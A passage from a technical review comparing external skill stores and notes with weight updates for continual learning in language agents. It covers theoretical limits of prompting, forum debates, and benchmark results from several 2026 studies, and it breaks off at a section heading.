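A library that stays the same can lose value when the model improves. *COMPOSER*, which describes a successor to PRODIGY's method of learning rules, defines a rule's utility as conditional on the planner that uses it. For language agents, S in the formula therefore depends on the model. Suppose a newer model can do the job without the skill and uses only 500 extra tokens, instead of 2,000. The skill now has to apply in 20% of tasks to break even, four times as many as before.

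Some evidence suggests that stronger models need a memory less. On the puzzle stream, GPT-5.5 gained two points at its peak, while the three weaker models gained between 12 and 22. GPT-5.5 had less room to improve, but it also closed the smallest share of the gap to a perfect score, about 9% compared with 30% for Claude Sonnet 5. If GPT-5.5's gain amounts to one puzzle, though, this comparison is very uncertain.

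The banking tasks show the opposite pattern. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 14.9 points and Mistral Large's by 10.6, even though Claude started with a rate about four times as high. A stronger model can solve more puzzles without help, but it can't deduce a bank's private rules, and it may apply them better once it has them. Curated skills also continued to help newer models in the later SkillsBench experiments.

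None of these experiments follows one library through successive generations of a model. An operator who switches models can check whether each frequently used skill still helps by running a sample of tasks with and without it and comparing success rates and costs. Rarely used skills are harder to assess. A skill that applies in 1% of tasks will come up only about five times in a random sample of 500, so the operator would have to choose test tasks specifically for it.

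## What can a fixed model with an external store not learn?

The model that reads a skill library stays frozen, so some abilities may be out of reach whatever the files contain. Mathematical results on this question seem at first to conflict. Some prove that a frozen model with a memory can carry out any computation, while others prove that nothing placed before an input can change certain parts of how the model processes it.

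### Running any program, one step at a time

A language model that reads a limited amount of text and always answers the same prompt the same way is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine can't, for example, check whether the brackets in a formula match when the formula can be any length. Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that adding a read-write memory to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B removes this limit without changing the model's weights.

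His proof has the model imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape of symbols. At each step the machine reads one symbol and looks up in a table what to write, which way to move and which state to enter. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. Schuurmans chose a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, and wrote one prompt for each state. The system then runs in a loop:

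1. Ordinary software fetches the next prompt from the memory and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape.
2. The model reads the prompt, which contains worked examples and at most one if-then rule, and outputs what to write, where to move and which prompt comes next.
3. The software finds these instructions by simple pattern matching, updates the memory and starts again, unless the next instruction is "halt".

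In state A, for instance, the machine moves right after either symbol, but goes to state B after a 0 and stays in A after a 1. There are only 29 cases to check, because one state does the same thing for both symbols. The model got all 29 right. Since Schuurmans had set it to always give its most probable answer, this completes the proof, provided that the memory can grow without limit. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that a language model doesn't need the external memory to be universal.

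A system that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one. Schuurmans wrote the prompts himself, and somebody would also have to write a useful program on the tape. The method also takes a great deal of computation. A model with 540 billion weights does about a trillion arithmetic operations for every token it reads, and each step of the Turing machine takes a prompt of at least several hundred tokens. An ordinary processor can look up the same table entry in a few operations.

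The model also had surprising difficulty with the rules. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed, and that he couldn't get reliable answers to "if, then, else" rules. His result makes it difficult to claim that a frozen model with a store could never compute something, but it doesn't show whether an agent could discover what to store or whether using it would be practical.

### What a prefix does to attention

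In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied the limits of adapting a model through its input, with either ordinary prompts or prefix-tuning. In prefix-tuning, developers train a set of vectors and insert them before the input at each layer of the network. These vectors don't have to correspond to words, so they allow more freedom than text does.

The limit comes from the way attention works. For each token, an attention layer gives every token j that it can read a score s_j, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored for those tokens. Without a prefix, the attention weight on token j of the content is

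A_j = exp(s_j) / Z_C

Here Z_C is the sum of exp(s) over the content. A prefix adds its own sum, Z_P, to the denominator:

A'_j = exp(s_j) / (Z_P + Z_C) = (1 − λ) · A_j, where λ = Z_P / (Z_P + Z_C)

new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × prefix output

A prefix can reduce the attention a model gives to the other words, but it can't change their relative shares. Suppose three words have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the attention. The weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first word still gets twice as much attention as the second. Training the model's own weights could reverse that order. If the prefix is a single vector, it can only shift the layer's output in one fixed direction, by a varying amount. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* by Petrov and colleagues therefore describes prefix-tuning as strictly less expressive than full training,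 and concludes that it can't teach a model tasks that require new attention patterns.

This holds only within one layer. A prefix in a lower layer changes what the higher layers receive, and so can change their scores (*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 2026). *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes significantly altered attention patterns in language models even when prefix-tuning performed badly. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that fixed attention explains the poor performance.

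Later theorems show how much a prefix can do across many layers. In *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi reached a more favourable answer to their earlier question. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), they proved that a suitable network with a prefix can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function, though longer sequences require more layers. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

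These theorems are about networks that mathematicians designed for the proofs, so they don't establish what a particular commercial model can do. Universality doesn't even require training. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that one attention layer with random weights can approximate a very broad class of functions, given the right prompt vectors. In their construction, the prompt supplies all the information about the function, so we can infer little from universality about how well a model can learn from notes.

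### Limits on written prompts

Most skill libraries contain words and code, which are harder to tune than vectors. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They also proved that for some sets of questions and answers, no prompt of reasonable length can make a fixed model give those answers. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely help, and very long ones tend to outweigh the question, so the model gives the same answer to different questions.

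A prompt has limited capacity because the number of possible prompts of a given length is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about 2^16,610. A set of 17,000 yes-or-no questions has 2^17,000 possible patterns of answers, so most of those patterns can't be produced by any such prompt. An external store can get around this limit by supplying different text for each question. For example, an agent can use a phone directory of any size if it can find the right page.

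The theorems also cover the worst case, and results in practice are often much better. Yu and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to guarantee that a prompt will work on new questions grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. SkillOpt worked with a few dozen training tasks, but its optimizer was choosing among sensible pieces of advice, a tiny fraction of all possible token strings.

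Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, offer a more intuitive account of what prompting can't do. They treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor that has learned many possible tasks k. A prompt changes how probable each task seems, but not the set of tasks:

p(y | x, prompt) = Σ_k P(k | x, prompt) · p(y | x, k)

Suppose a network is trained only on coins that land heads either 30% or 70% of the time. After a long run of heads, it will predict a 70% chance of heads. No run, however long, will make it predict 90%, though changing its weights could. Genewein and colleagues support the theory with experiments on simple examples. The theory is harder to apply to a large language model, because nobody can list all the tasks it was trained on.

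### Changing the policy without changing the model

In the *Memento-Skills* formula, an agent's behaviour is a similar average of the frozen model's responses to the stored items, weighted by how likely the selection rule μ is to pick each item. Suppose a store holds two guides to a customs form, and the model fills in the form correctly 90% of the time with the first guide and 20% with the second. If the agent picks a guide at random, it succeeds in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of cases. If it learns to pick the first guide nine times out of ten, it succeeds in 83% of cases, even though the model responds to each guide exactly as before.

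*Memento-Skills* cites a proof that, under certain conditions, the selection rule μ converges to the best possible rule. But because the result is a weighted average over stored items, even perfect selection can't beat the model's response with the best single item. In the example, perfect selection gives 90%, and the agent needs a better guide to go further. The proof doesn't show that a better guide exists or that the agent could write one.

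Code is partly exempt from this limit because the model only has to choose the right program and call it. The program can do work the model couldn't do reliably by itself, as the Game of 24 solver did.

In tests, the system outscored a version whose skills stayed fixed by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. During learning, it had help from a judge that compared its answers with the correct ones. Skills carried over to new questions best when the library's subjects matched the benchmark's.

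### Facts and procedures

Facts and procedures are the easiest kinds of knowledge to write down. In a 2025 post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025), Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that AI lacked a whole way of learning, which he called "system prompt learning". He says that models gain knowledge in their first stage of training and habits in later fine-tuning, but that people often learn by making an explicit note of what to try next time. He proposes that a model should do the same and gradually write itself a book on how to solve problems. He expects this to need less data than reinforcement learning because a written review of an attempt contains far more information than a single reward.

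Experiments support much of this. GEPA's prompts beat GRPO on average with far fewer attempts, and agents improved at banking tasks after writing down rules from corrections. But Karpathy wrote only that problem-solving strategies shouldn't go into the weights "immediately/exclusively", and he asked how a system might gradually turn its notes into habits, so he wasn't claiming that text is enough for everything.

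The forum post *When Memories Get Good* makes a stronger claim for stores, predicting that better notes and longer contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough. It also describes a failure in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note where it wasn't relevant, while Claude ignored the note. The prediction depends on models getting better at using their notes, and the memories that decayed on the long puzzle stream show that models can't yet be trusted to maintain them.

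### Perception and fast judgement

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that notes fail for skills that people can't put into words. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who starts from them. He argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

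He bases the argument on more than a hundred hours of trying to use language models for his podcast. The models were mediocre at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and they didn't improve with practice as his human editors did. He also describes the coding tool Claude Code undoing an optimization after summarizing a long session, because the summary left out the reason for the change. His evidence is one user's experience from mid-2025, with no controlled comparison.

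The saxophone example understates the value of notes, because each new student is a beginner, while a model can already do most of the job at the start of a session. Patel also reports that when he wrote an essay with a model and kept replacing its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs. The weights hadn't changed, so the model must have picked up some of his taste from the examples in its context. It lost this when the session ended, but storing the paragraphs themselves might have preserved it. In the household tasks, raw records of earlier attempts worked better than summaries.

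Raw records of experience can be enormous. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens can hold only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that eight months of work would take ten billion. If text and audio were enough, about 40 million tokens could cover several months. Tacit skills that depend on images are therefore much harder to keep in context than skills that depend on words.

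Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Patel's essay that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thinks AI systems do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and need more examples, but are improving at both. He also thinks some fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks. This answers Patel's pessimism about AI, but it relies on changing the weights, so it doesn't support the case for external stores. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected gradual progress, with human-level learning on the job perhaps another five to ten years away.

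Code can hold some skills that are difficult to describe, such as the grasping function that Kimi K3 reused in the robot experiments. An agent could also train a small image classifier and save it as a tool. The language model would stay frozen, but the agent would be storing another network's weights, so this would combine the two kinds of learning. Training such a tool also requires examples with reliable labels, which are hard to get for something like an editor's taste.

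### New concepts

Steven Byrnes makes the most ambitious argument against stores in the LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* and the discussion below it. He argues that a frozen model can use concepts from its training but can't become fluent in a new field. Byrnes asks readers to imagine Grog, a prehistoric man who has a database of a thousand textbooks and must design a cheaper laser scanner. The database would be useless to Grog until he had spent years learning what the words in it meant.

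Byrnes proposes a test. Developers would train a language model on data from which they had removed everything to do with linear algebra, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it would fail on difficult problems that went beyond the books. His reasoning has three steps:

- The concepts build on one another. A reader can't make sense of eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication.
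- A model has a fixed number of layers in which to process its context before it produces each token. Later layers can't pass their results back to earlier ones, except through the tokens it writes.
- Notes are just more text. When the model comes to write the next token, it has to make sense of the textbooks and its notes all over again, with the same weights.

A commenter addressed as Alex replied that written notes overcome the second limit. Once the model has worked something out, it can write a simpler explanation that its early layers can process quickly. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit it. Alex agreed that current models are bad at this. Another commenter objected that the early layers can use what the model has worked out only after it is put into words, which carry limited information. Alex accepted this but thought words might carry enough.

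A model that starts afresh at each token can still multiply long numbers by writing down partial results, because each step involves only a few digits. Schuurmans's Turing machine is an extreme case of this. Byrnes accepts that a model could imitate such a machine, but says it could do so without understanding the computation, and he doesn't consider this a realistic way to make progress.

The disagreement is therefore about whether work with new concepts can be split into steps that the old weights can handle. Some of it clearly can, since "a matrix is a table of numbers" uses only familiar words and a stored program can do the multiplication. Research is more demanding because a mathematician may need dozens of new concepts at once, and a model that had to look up or work out each one again might be too slow to make progress.

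The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* claims that a few examples can teach a model simpler concepts, such as a new notation or an abstract pattern. Results on the ARC-AGI puzzles support part of this claim, since GPT-5.5 could infer the rule in most of them without any memory. But these rules are small and don't build on one another as the ideas in a branch of mathematics do.

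Success at long programming tasks wouldn't settle the question either. Byrnes argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code could finish an eight-hour task by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but this argument makes his view hard to test on any subject the training data covers.

Other commenters looked for frozen networks that had learned how to learn. One commenter trained a small network to imitate a simple algorithm for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps, and reported that it kept learning correctly up to step 100. Another cited research in which a model imitated another system's whole learning history, but conceded after Byrnes's questions that a key graph didn't show the model outperforming that system. The first example shows that fixed weights can carry out a learning rule for longer than they did in training, though in a far simpler setting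 than linear algebra.

Byrnes says that nobody has run his experiment. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to give one copy of the model the textbooks, a large store for notes and the ability to run code, and train another copy on the same textbooks. They would then test both on problems that the books don't solve. Both copies would need the same computing budget, and the first would need enough time to write and revise its own explanations.

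## How do external stores and weight updates compare on the same tasks?

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but two groups ran easier versions of it in 2026. Each gave one small model a series of ordinary tasks and compared learning through text with learning through weight updates. Mirtaheri and colleagues studied an agent that stays in one environment, such as a single code repository, and found that text helped much more than weight updates. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues changed the tasks and facts as the model learned, and concluded that prompts alone aren't enough in most of these cases.

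### An agent that stays in one environment

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 109 tasks in four environments. The model had to fix 22 faults in xarray (a Python library), organise files with AppWorld's simulated apps, take measurements in ScienceWorld's laboratory, and correct 44 faulty queries to a financial database. In each environment, it met the tasks one at a time, in five different random orders. It made 16 scored attempts at each task and only then learned from them. Before moving on, it made 16 more attempts for practice and learned from those too.

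The external store was the raw record of past attempts and their outcomes, which the harness copied into the context up to a limit of about 76,000 tokens. In the GRPO condition, the agent had no such record, and GRPO updated a small set of added weights after every round. A third condition combined the two by using GRPO to train the model on attempts it had made with earlier attempts in its context. The table shows average success rates in percent for the best-performing store, which kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts once it was full.

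| Environment | No learning | GRPO | Past attempts in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| AppWorld | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Financial database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Mean | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

The 20.6-point gain from context is solid, since this store beat the baseline in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. The extra 2.2 points from adding GRPO are less certain. Across the five task orders, GRPO changed the mean by between -0.6 and +6.7 points, and the average change is less than two standard errors from zero. But GRPO also raised the mean with the three other stores the researchers tried. With one of these, which also kept failed attempts, it added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations. It also helped in two larger environments, though the researchers tested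 only one task order in each.

A few examples made a large difference. On xarray, the agent solved 35.6% of tasks using a version of the store that, by the end, had room for only about three of the 21 earlier tasks.

Two features of the experiment favoured the store over GRPO. GRPO had 32 attempts per task to learn from, so even on the database it trained on only 1,408 attempts, compared with 24,000 for each benchmark in GEPA's experiments. The database had about twice as many tasks as any other environment and was the only one where GRPO alone matched the store, so a longer series of tasks might favour training. The researchers also limited xarray attempts to 40 turns instead of the usual 250, which made the time the agent saved by using past attempts matter more.

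The result also may not apply to skill libraries, because the store held raw attempts and no code. The experiment shows that experience stored as text can beat a short period of training, but it did not include a library of tested programs.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

With past attempts in its context, the agent no longer had to rediscover how each environment worked. It searched the xarray code less, almost stopped reading AppWorld's documentation, and looked around the laboratory less often. Even its successful attempts took fewer turns. After training with GRPO alone, the agent explored about as much as the untrained model.

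But the agent also skipped steps it still needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running anything first. An old attempt can show how the tables fit together, but not whether a new query is right.

Adding GRPO restored much of the checking but not the lookups. The agent was more likely to rerun a test after editing code, read data back after changing it, and try a query before submitting it. One AppWorld task required it to split a $119 electricity bill equally between a user and three roommates. In one attempt guided only by past attempts, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted immediately. In an attempt after GRPO training, it calculated each share as 119 / 4 = $29.75, sent the requests and then checked them. The number of successful attempts rose from 10 out of 16 to all 16.

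Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that GRPO corrects shortcuts that the context encourages. Suppose all of an agent's attempts have the same examples in context, but half include a check and succeed while the other half copy an old attempt and fail. GRPO then reinforces the attempts that include a check. The store supplies facts about the environment, and training improves how the model uses them.

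This explanation fits the results, but the researchers caution that they haven't shown the checks caused the improvement. In the electricity task, the agent read data back after its last change in 43.8% of attempts, yet every attempt succeeded. On one database task, an agent trained with GRPO always ran a query first and passed twice in 16 attempts, while another agent never did and passed six times.

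That other agent learned through SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which a copy of the model gets a hint, such as a successful attempt at the same task, and the model learns to match that copy's predictions without the hint. SDPO alone scored 27.1%, slightly below the untrained model. Combined with a store, it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The copy with the hint may take the same shortcuts as an agent with old attempts in its context, and SDPO would then reinforce those shortcuts.

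The researchers also tested agents that had learned by both routes after removing either the store or the trained weights. On xarray tasks it had already seen, one agent scored 43.8% with both, 32.1% with only its trained weights and 23.6% with only its store. On AppWorld, the store alone kept most of the benefit, while the trained weights alone did worse than the original model, so some of the training was useful only alongside the store. When the researchers moved stores between environments, those from the other three all helped on xarray and all hurt on AppWorld, so a store that helps with one kind of work can hurt performance on another.

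### Moving to a different kind of task

Harrington and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and trained it on three unrelated tasks in order. ToolUse requires calling the right program with the right inputs, FinQA asks for calculations from financial reports, and SciKE-Bio consists of multiple-choice biology questions. Each stage had 500 training examples. The researchers tested eight ways of carrying learning from one stage to the next:

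- GEPA and ACE changed only text, the former by rewriting a prompt and the latter by adding to a playbook.
- SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to produce the correct answers. SDFT did this too, but also pulled the model towards the predictions of its own previous version.
- GRPO trained on rewards. SDPO trained on pairs of better and worse answers, so it differed from the method of the same name in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study.
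- Cartridges trained a block of vectors that stands in for a long text, with the model itself frozen. In-place TTT adjusted some weights for each input and then reset them.

After each stage, the researchers tested the model on all three tasks. If R_{i,j} is the score on task j after stage i, the average change on earlier tasks by the end of K stages is

backward transfer = [ (R_{K,1} − R_{1,1}) + … + (R_{K,K−1} − R_{K−1,K−1}) ] / (K − 1)

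A negative value means later learning damaged earlier learning. GEPA improved by almost 40% on FinQA during that stage, then lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. ACE had a milder version of the same problem. Cartridges and In-place TTT learned little. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three tasks, probably because it was anchored to its previous version.

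The scoring made forgetting look worse because each task required a different answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. A model whose prompt has come to describe only biology questions could therefore lose marks on FinQA even if it can still do the calculations.

### Changed facts and weak trends

The researchers also tested whether a model could replace outdated facts without damaging others. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, trained the model on facts that had changed, and tested it on both changed and unchanged facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA scored 0.24 on the last set of changed facts, the highest of any method, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points on changed facts without a similar loss on unchanged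 ones.

Much of that damage seems to come from the data. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry or reorder a list, so they contain no new fact to learn. After the researchers removed such edits and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT and SDPO no longer damaged the unchanged facts. SFT and SDFT failed to learn the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. This small gain comes from a single run with 50 test questions per set.

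GEPA's lead on the original data is also doubtful, because its optimizer chose prompts by their scores on a validation set of changed facts, and the paper lists no separate test set. More importantly, none of the eight methods could look up one fact at a time. An agent can update a file with a new mayor or a new record without changing anything else, so this experiment doesn't show that changed facts belong in the weights.

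In another test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. It learned from the reports for 2015 to 2020 in order. Any real pattern in such data is weak. GEPA, ACE and GRPO all got worse at predicting later years, while SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, compared with about 50% for the untrained model. But the final comparison covered only one future year, with 50 test reports, so the standard error is about 7 points and the 62% is fairly weak evidence that the model had learned a lasting pattern.

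### Tasks that build on the agent's own actions

The remaining test was closer to office work. An agent had to complete chains of up to ten steps in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a particular email. Each step depended on the earlier ones, and software checked the state of the app after every step.

Here both text playbooks and training helped at every chain length. With an ACE playbook, Qwen3-32B completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4% without one. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B completed no chains longer than one step. Afterward, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains and 20.0% of five-step chains. Success still fell sharply as chains grew longer, and the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

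These figures can't show which method is better. The model that used the playbook was four times the size of the other, and the playbook came from only 25 to 30 of that model's own chains, with no held-out set to test it on. The smaller model learned from a stronger teacher's successful attempts, including 1,360 for the three-step chains alone. Harrington and colleagues' advice against relying on prompts therefore rests mainly on the other tests.

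### Several prompts instead of one

One objection to the three-task test is that GEPA had to carry a single prompt forward and accepted changes based only on the current task, which favored overwriting finance advice with biology advice. A sensible operator would save the two prompts in separate files.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, tested a version of this idea on the same three tasks. (This is not the Liu who tested searches among 34,000 skills.) Their system, EFRE, starts with one prompt and keeps up to 20 recent examples that the prompt has helped to solve. When it has a revised prompt that improves results on new examples, it also tries the revision on the old ones. If R(f; H) is the score of prompt f on its history H, the revision f′ replaces f only if

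R(f′; H) ≥ 0.9 × R(f; H)

If the revision fails this check, EFRE tries to revise one of its other prompts. If it can't revise any of them without losing too much, it writes a new prompt. A model then reads the collection and chooses a prompt for each question, without being told which task the question comes from.

Liu and colleagues also reran the other methods. The table shows their results with Qwen3-8B, in percent, with backward transfer calculated from their scores.

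| Method | What it changes | FinQA after its own stage | FinQA at the end | Average of all three tasks at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | Weights | 69.7 | 68.8 | 58.1 | −1.2 |
| SDPO | Weights | 62.8 | 58.3 | 58.7 | −2.3 |
| GRPO | Weights | 65.8 | 65.7 | 55.6 | −8.5 |
| GEPA | One prompt | 53.2 | 28.1 | 40.6 | −12.1 |
| ACE | One playbook | 44.3 | 34.8 | 42.1 | −4.3 |
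| EFRE, Qwen3-8B writes the prompts | Several prompts | 65.8 | 63.8 | 58.8 | −0.6 |
| EFRE, GPT-5.6-Luna writes the prompts | Several prompts | 69.8 | 68.3 | 63.1 | +0.4 |

GEPA again lost most of its FinQA gain, while EFRE kept nearly all of its gain. A frozen model with the right kind of store can therefore learn these three tasks in turn without much forgetting, so the objection to Harrington and colleagues' conclusion is largely correct. But the evidence that text is better than training is weaker. EFRE's 7.5-point lead over GRPO depends on having a more capable model, GPT-5.6-Luna, write the prompts. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own prompts, EFRE and SDPO scored within a hundredth of a point of each other.

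Even a tie has practical value because EFRE used less GPU time. With Qwen3-8B writing the prompts, all three stages took a total of 6.8 hours, compared with 50.4 for SDPO and 75.6 for GRPO. The prompts could also be reused with another model. Those developed for GPT-5.6-Luna gave Qwen3-8B an average of 65.0%, slightly more than those developed for Qwen3-8B itself.

However, separate prompts are probably not the main reason for EFRE's success. Liu and colleagues tested EFRE without its check on old examples. EFRE writes a new prompt only when a revision fails this check, so without it the system must have carried a single prompt forward, as GEPA does. During the biology stage, this version lost an average of 2.6 points on earlier tasks, compared with 0.3 for the full system and 11.8 for GEPA. Most of the difference from GEPA must therefore come from something else, perhaps how EFRE writes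 and accepts revisions.

Another result supports this. When EFRE picked one of its prompts at random for each question, its score on FinQA still rose by 37.6 points during that stage, compared with 44.6 when a model chose the prompt. Random choice should have done much worse if each prompt suited only one kind of work. Some of the prompts served more than one task, and many may contain general advice that helps with all three.

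### Do the results hold for frontier models?

Models with eight or nine billion parameters are far less capable than frontier models. A stronger model might make better use of its notes, or might already check its work without extra training. Either would reduce the advantage of changing its weights.

The forgetting, at least, isn't limited to small models. On the same three tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna's FinQA score with GEPA rose to 68.3%, then fell to 46.2% after the biology stage. With EFRE, it fell only from 77.8% to 73.8%. GPT-5.6-Luna started well ahead of Qwen3-8B on all three tasks, though it isn't the most capable model in its family.

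Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa, Glaze and colleagues introduced in June 2026, tests agents on sequences of related tasks, such as answering questions about one database or playing poker against an opponent whose weaknesses they can discover. It can compare an agent that keeps its experience against the same model starting fresh each time. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, the benchmark's developers found that keeping the raw history can beat specially designed memory systems.

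Liu and colleagues ran six of the benchmark's tasks with two models. A score of 0 matches a fixed reference for each task and 100 matches an upper reference. The averages were:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in context | −3.5 | 22.2 |
| ACE | −2.8 | 9.7 |
| GEPA | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| EFRE | 18.0 | 36.3 |

EFRE ranked first and GEPA second with both the weaker and the stronger model. ACE's playbook did much worse than plain examples with GPT-5.6-Luna, which fits the finding about raw history. But the scores are relative to a fixed reference, not to the same model without memory, so a stronger model would score higher even if it learned nothing. Liu and colleagues also did not test weight updates on these tasks.

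*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers stronger models. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's assistant lists which fixes to a chip design affect the company's products, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts and tests the fixes, checks their security, and then writes a notice for customers. The exam's developers tested 17 combinations of model and harness with frozen weights, but the agents could keep notes and skills from one task to the next.

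With feedback and a second submission after a failure, the best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Across all combinations, the second chance added a median of 5.3 points. That gain includes the benefit of a retry, and passing one level gives the agent a chance to pass the next. It doesn't measure the value of memory, because the agents kept their notes whether they had one submission or two.

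The low scores aren't good evidence that frontier agents fail to learn, either. To pass a level, an agent must meet every one of its roughly 27 criteria. If it met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass a level only 0.97^27 ≈ 44% of the time. An agent may have remembered everything useful from earlier levels and still failed a level by missing one detail.

The exam shows that frontier agents with frozen weights have plenty of room to improve at professional work. It didn't test weight updates, so it can't show whether they would help these agents more. All the direct comparisons between text and training use small open models, partly because outside researchers can't freely retrain the strongest commercial ones.

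### A case where weight updates won

In one online comparison, however, weight updates did better than learning from examples in context. The task tested whether an agent could follow instructions under adversarial conditions. The updates came from CLaaS, a system cited by Mirtaheri and colleagues, which updates a deployed agent's weights from its experience. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues presented it in June 2026.

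The difference may come from what the agent had to learn. In a code repository or a set of apps, an old attempt contains reusable facts, such as where a function is or which inputs it takes. Following instructions under pressure depends more on responding consistently than on knowing facts. Old examples may therefore offer little to look up, and they compete with any adversarial text in the context. This explanation fits the earlier finding that GRPO restored checks that the context had discouraged. But it is a guess, because the two studies used different tasks and procedures, and CLaaS's result comes from a single task.

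Taken together, the results suggest that the better route depends on what changes:

| What changes | What did better | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The task, within one environment | Past attempts in context, with a further gain from GRPO | Good for one small model (Mirtaheri and colleagues) |
| The kind of task, with one prompt carried forward | Weight updates, especially SDFT and SDPO | Good, since Liu and colleagues found much the same as Harrington and colleagues |
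| The kind of task, with several prompts | A tie, or prompts if a stronger model writes them | Moderate, from three runs of one sequence (Liu and colleagues) |
| Individual facts | GRPO and SDPO, by a small margin | Weak, with no test of a store that looks up facts (Harrington and colleagues) |
| A weak trend in noisy data | SDFT | Weak, with 50 test reports per year (Harrington and colleagues) |
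| The state of an app, through the agent's own actions | Both a playbook and fine-tuning helped | No direct comparison (Harrington and colleagues) |
| Adversarial attempts to disrupt instructions | Weight updates | One task (CLaaS) |

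## When is it worth training a stored skill into the weights?

An agent can use a skill from a file for months, and its developers can then train the skill into the model's weights so that the agent no longer has to read the file. Researchers call this internalization.

A skill that works well from a file can still have drawbacks. It takes up context whenever the agent uses it, the agent has to find it, and the model has to decide to open it. Models often fail to open the skill, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it could choose whether to load SkillsBench's curated skills.

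Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, collected 3,352,057 records of real agent sessions. The agent loaded a skill successfully and then took at least one further action in only 108,514 of them, or 3.2%. Most sessions therefore got no benefit from the skill files. However, the count includes sessions for which no suitable skill existed, so agents didn't necessarily miss a useful skill in the other 96.8%.

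### Taking skills away during training

SKILL0, a method that Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) present in *SKILL0*, lets a model practise with skills and removes them as training goes on. The model learns by a version of GRPO, with the skill files and its recent history in the context (as an image, which takes fewer tokens than text). Every ten training steps, the system tests each skill file k on practice tasks of the matching kind:

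Δ_k = success rate with the skills − success rate without them

If Δ_k is zero or negative, the model no longer benefits from the file, and the system drops it. The system ranks the remaining files by Δ_k and keeps as many as a shrinking budget allows. For household tasks, the budget was six files, then three, then none, so the system dropped the last files even if they still helped.

This schedule matters because when Lu and colleagues kept all six files in the context throughout training, the model's success rate fell by more than 12 points once they took the files away. To get a skill into the weights, the model therefore has to practise without the files as well as with them.

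### Copying only the actions that helped

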